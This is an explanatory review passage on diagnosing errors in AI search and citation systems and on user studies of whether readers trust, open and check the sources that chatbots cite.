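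The system fixed 22.1% of failures when the diagnosis agreed with the label from a larger model, and 10.5% when it disagreed. This suggests that the choice of repair matters, although the cases with disagreement may have been harder. The diagnoses agreed with the labels 81.3% of the time overall but only 62.0% of the time for misguided queries, which are hard to tell apart from good queries that failed. The success rate was highest, at 39.5%, for answers in the wrong form, which most readers would not have considered wrong.

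Some errors can be repaired by changing a setting. Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026) built *RECTIFY*, a tool that sorts errors into 23 types, proposes a change for each and lets the developer try it. They tested it on 100 questions about fictional companies. Reordering the search results improved all seven answers that had been affected by irrelevant passages. Retrieving six passages instead of three improved five of the eight answers that had lacked some of the evidence, left two unchanged and made one worse. These samples are tiny, and the same small model wrote and judged the answers. The tool also reran only the affected questions, so the test didn't check whether a change harmed answers that were already correct.

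### Why a search is hard to repeat

All these tests require repeating a search with one thing changed, which is difficult on the live web because pages and search results change. *CAFE* (2026) gives this as a reason for using a fixed collection instead of a live search service. Liang and colleagues had their systems diagnose saved logs for the same reason.

The model's choices also vary from run to run. With 20 runs, an observed success rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points in either direction. That many runs is enough to detect the improvement from 30% to 90% in the museum example, but not one from 30% to 40%. Narrowing the margin to five points takes more than 300 runs.

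Variation builds up over a long investigation. If an agent runs 20 searches, and each has a 90% chance of going as it did the first time, the whole run will repeat only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Restarting from a saved log just before the suspected step is therefore better than repeating everything.

Hosted search, in which the provider runs the search and passes the results to the model, makes the faulty step harder to find. When the provider hides the text of those results, developers can't edit one fact in it or use influence scores to choose which passage to edit first.

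### What developers can control

Developers can still run some of the tests on hosted search. OpenAI lets them restrict a search to up to 100 domains, or block up to 100. Blocking a site and asking again tests whether that site was a bad source. Restricting the search to the museum's own site would test whether the tool can find the right page there.

OpenAI's option to search only stored copies removes one source of change, but the copies or their ranking may still change from week to week. For its reasoning models, OpenAI also lets developers remove the usual limit on how much text a search returns. If a wrong answer becomes right without the limit, the limit probably cut a passage the model needed. Removing it can make runs slower and more expensive, so this may work better as a test than as a permanent fix.

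Developers have the most control when they supply the documents themselves. Anthropic's *Search results* describes a format for giving Claude text with a title and a source, which Claude then cites as it would a web page. Anthropic recommends this for testing citations with known content. Developers can hold the passages fixed, edit one fact or remove one document. Claude cites whole blocks of text, so dividing a page into smaller blocks shows more precisely which passage it is citing.

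This tests how the model reads and cites, but not how it searches. The supplied text may also differ from what hosted search would have returned. Developers who need to trace errors regularly can avoid both problems by running their own search engine, saving every query, ranking and passage, and giving the results to the model in this format, but they then have to build and maintain the search themselves. People who use a finished app usually can't do any of this, though they can reword the question or paste in the page they think the model should have used.

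## Whether readers use the sources they are shown

Developers who trace a fault have tools, time and a reason to check the sources. Most people who see citations only want an answer, and the citations protect them from errors only if someone checks the sources.

Studies of these readers measure trust, reliance and accuracy. Trust is how far people say they believe an answer, reliance is whether they adopt it, and accuracy is whether they end up with the right answer. To be accurate, readers have to accept the model's answers when they are right and reject them when they are wrong. Someone who believes and adopts every answer shows high trust and high reliance but is only as accurate as the model, so a study that measures only trust can't show whether citations help readers reach the right answer.

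### Citations and reported trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, recruited 303 people online and had each of them type ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations depending on the group. Some participants saw links from a web search for the answer, and others saw links from other people's questions. The software ran the search after ChatGPT had written the answer, so even the relevant links were not its sources.

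Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although random links increased trust less than relevant ones did. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. The effect was small. The reported statistics imply that the number of citations explained about 0.7% of the variation in ratings, and answers without citations already averaged 7.73. The test treated some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the result is less certain than it looks.

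Ding and colleagues counted it as a check when a participant held the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Checked answers with random links averaged 7.55, not significantly different from answers with no citations. Checking may have reduced participants' trust, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it.

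In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. For seven of the questions, the researchers also prepared a version with one link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with the bad link, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants spent the longest on the first question, but even there they showed no sign of noticing bad links.

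The result is clearer for broken links than for irrelevant ones. Only two questions had an irrelevant link, and the margin of error for those was larger than the benefit of adding references. Li and Aral also changed only one link per answer, whereas some participants in the other experiment saw only random links. A person who noticed a random link might well have distrusted the answers that followed.

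### When the answer is wrong

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured confidence, reliance and accuracy separately. They gave 308 US adults eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta got half of them wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

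| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone reversed this by making people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which improved accuracy. But sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, and more than two thirds still accepted the wrong answer. An explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

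The best format depends on how often the model is right. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, people gave the right answer 52.6% of the time with sources and 51.5% with both. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the figures would be 69% and 74%. Someone who accepted every answer would then score 90%, so readers who doubt a good model without checking can end up less accurate than if they had trusted it.

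Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who were shown sources but didn't open any. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so the sources may not explain all of the difference. Even people who opened a source usually got the question wrong. The conditions were also favourable, because the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. Bad sources might raise confidence just as much without helping anyone find the error, but the experiment did not test this.

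Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers. One said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation". Three people who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea.

### How often people open the sources

The share of people who look at sources depends heavily on what they are doing. The table compares four studies, which used different measures.

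| Study | Situation | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Ordinary Google searches | Clicking one of the first three cited links | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Rating trust in answers | Revealing a link's address | 9.8% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | Answering set questions | Opening at least one source | 25.8% of answers |
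| Kim and colleagues, observed sessions | Answering questions while thinking aloud | Opening sources | 63.8% |

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with an AI Overview (26% against 16%). The study can't show that the summaries caused these differences, although the differences remained when the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and differences between people.

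The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. Chapekis and colleagues collected the summaries in April, by which time some of the links may have changed, and counted only the first three links. Many searches also don't require checking a source. For example, someone who wants a film's running time may reasonably accept the summary.

People asked to judge accuracy may not open the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge accuracy using nine chat systems. ChatGPT's references had the highest rates of hovering (about 22%) and clicking (about 12%). Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

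The display can change how people look at sources without changing how much they trust the answer. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write a short essay on a policy question with help from a chat system. They compared four ways of showing sources: a collapsed list, a card that popped up when the mouse was over a citation, a list below each answer, and a sidebar that lined up sources with the text. Participants held the mouse over source cards about 33 times with the sidebar and six times with the pop-up cards. He and Liu found no significant effect on trust.

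Participants rarely opened the sources themselves. With the pop-up cards, they opened a source 1.2 times on average but put 5.4 citations in their essays. The task required at least four different sources, so many people must have cited pages they knew only from a title and a short extract. Readers of those essays would see citations that neither the model nor the writer had necessarily checked.

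The sidebar seemed to help when people had many citations to keep track of. A language model graded the essays for critical thinking, and essays written with the sidebar scored higher than those written with the collapsed list when the chat system had given many citations, but lower when it had given few. The crossover, based on the reported coefficients, was at roughly 18 citations. But He and Liu did not control how many citations each person received, so longer conversations or harder topics may explain part of the pattern.

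### What a check costs

An answer often has more sources than anyone is likely to read. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews on medical questions averaged 283 words, and those with citations cited an average of 8.5 sources. *Sources of Truth* (2026) reports medians of 10 to 12 citations for ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's summaries on English-language questions about mental health. ChatGPT's average was 32 because some answers had far more. At a minute per source, checking a typical answer to these questions would take 10 to 12 minutes, and finding one fact on a long page could take more than a minute.

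How an answer uses its sources also affects how long it takes to check. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared seven systems. One listed extracts, others summarised freely, and those in between quoted sources, paraphrased them or drew conclusions from them. Trained annotators rated answers to 480 questions and timed how long it took to check whether the citations supported each sentence.

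Answers that relied less on direct quotation seemed more useful, but their citations were worse and harder to check. Usefulness ratings rose by up to 200%, while the share of fully supported sentences fell by as much as half. (The scale ran from 1 to 3, so a 200% rise would span all of it unless the researchers rescaled the ratings.) Just paraphrasing the quotations added more than 40% to the checking time, and answers from the system that was slowest to check took about three times as long as those from the system that quoted.

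One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoting system gave four quotations about the films and directors but did not answer the question. The system that could draw conclusions answered "No" and named the two directors and their nationalities in one sentence with three citations. That answer is more useful, but the reader has to combine the sources to confirm it. These systems are old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but better summaries from newer models would not by themselves remove the need for this checking.

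A cited page may also rely on another page for its evidence. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an answer says that small models with extra training can outperform large ones in some cases. The cited paper makes this claim about translation but refers to another paper for the evidence. A reader who stops at the first paper has confirmed that someone made the claim, but has not seen the results behind it.

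### An interface that helps with checking

Attribution Gradients is an interface that Kambhamettu and colleagues designed to reduce these costs. It works with answers based on scientific papers:

1. The reader clicks a button beside a sentence, and the interface splits the sentence into claims.
2. Clicking a claim brings up extracts from the cited papers, with colours for support and contradiction. Paler colours mark extracts that rely on another paper for their evidence.
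3. Clicking an extract opens the paper at the highlighted passage, with a short note on how it relates to the claim.
4. If the passage relies on another paper, the reader can often bring up extracts from that paper too.

Twenty people, nearly all graduate students and most with some training in AI, each revised one answer with this interface and another with a standard one. The standard interface came with two commercial tools, one for asking questions about the papers and one that summarised them in a table. Participants had to correct a paragraph and add detail, as if for a colleague.

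| | Attribution Gradients | Standard interface and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers opened | 4.47 | 1.29 |
| Median time per visit to a paper | 103 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Average facts added | 4.40 | 3.25 |
| Participants who added a false fact | 0 | 5 |
| Average grade for the revision (1–5) | 3.65 | 2.35 |

The grades in the table came from an outside expert who didn't know which interface each person had used. They are good evidence that easier access to passages led people to read more and write better revisions. The evidence on finding errors is much weaker. Only 7% of the changes were corrections. All of these came from people using Attribution Gradients, but the difference was not statistically significant. The answers contained no planted errors, so there was no known number for participants to find.

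The interface helped even though its labels were often wrong. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had chosen and labelled the extracts. One of the researchers strictly checked 61 of them and found that only ten were precise evidence with the correct label. In a looser check of the material from the study, about half were relevant. Seven participants noticed a wrong label. The labels therefore helped readers find passages to read for themselves, but a reader who relied on the colours alone could easily have been misled.

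### Whether a few checkers can serve many readers

Citations may make people more confident without making them more careful. In the research, people were more confident in wrong answers that had sources, rarely opened the sources, and hardly reacted to a broken link. But good sources did make people in the experiment with Theta more accurate. Citations are also a poor sign that an answer is right. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Across six models, the relationship between citing and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant.

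Most readers may not need to check sources if they share the same answer, because a few experts or automatic tools can check it for everyone. Suppose 1% of readers open a source, as in ordinary searches, and 37% of those recognise a wrong answer, as in the experiment with Theta. The chance that at least one reader catches the error is about 98% (1 − 0.9963¹⁰⁰⁰) if 1,000 people read the same wrong answer, but only 0.4% if a chatbot writes the answer for one person. Even when someone catches an error, other readers benefit only if that person reports it and the company fixes it.

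Auditors avoid this problem by testing a sample of answers and publishing the results, as the journalists in the BBC and European Broadcasting Union study did. The results can help readers decide which systems to be wary of and give companies a reason to improve, but they can't show a reader whether the answer on the screen is correct.

The user studies provide little evidence about how well such experts work, because none asked developers to trace a fault or auditors to assess a system. Most tested lay readers, though the graduate students who used Attribution Gradients were closer to expert readers of research papers. The record may therefore be useful to professionals even though the public rarely opens links, and an ordinary reader may miss an error that a professional finds with a full log.

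Automatic checkers can examine every answer before anyone reads it. They already work well for simple faults such as dead links, but judging whether a page supports a claim is harder. Entailment checkers make mistakes at this, as did GPT-4o in Attribution Gradients.

Readers may respond more to a checker's verdict than to the fault itself. Li and Aral showed some participants answers with green highlighting where a search had found similar content and orange where it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Trust was 0.34 points lower when participants saw only the orange highlighting than when they saw both colours, while a bad link changed trust by only 0.02 points. A checker could therefore warn people who would never open a source, but they would be unlikely to notice when the checker was wrong.
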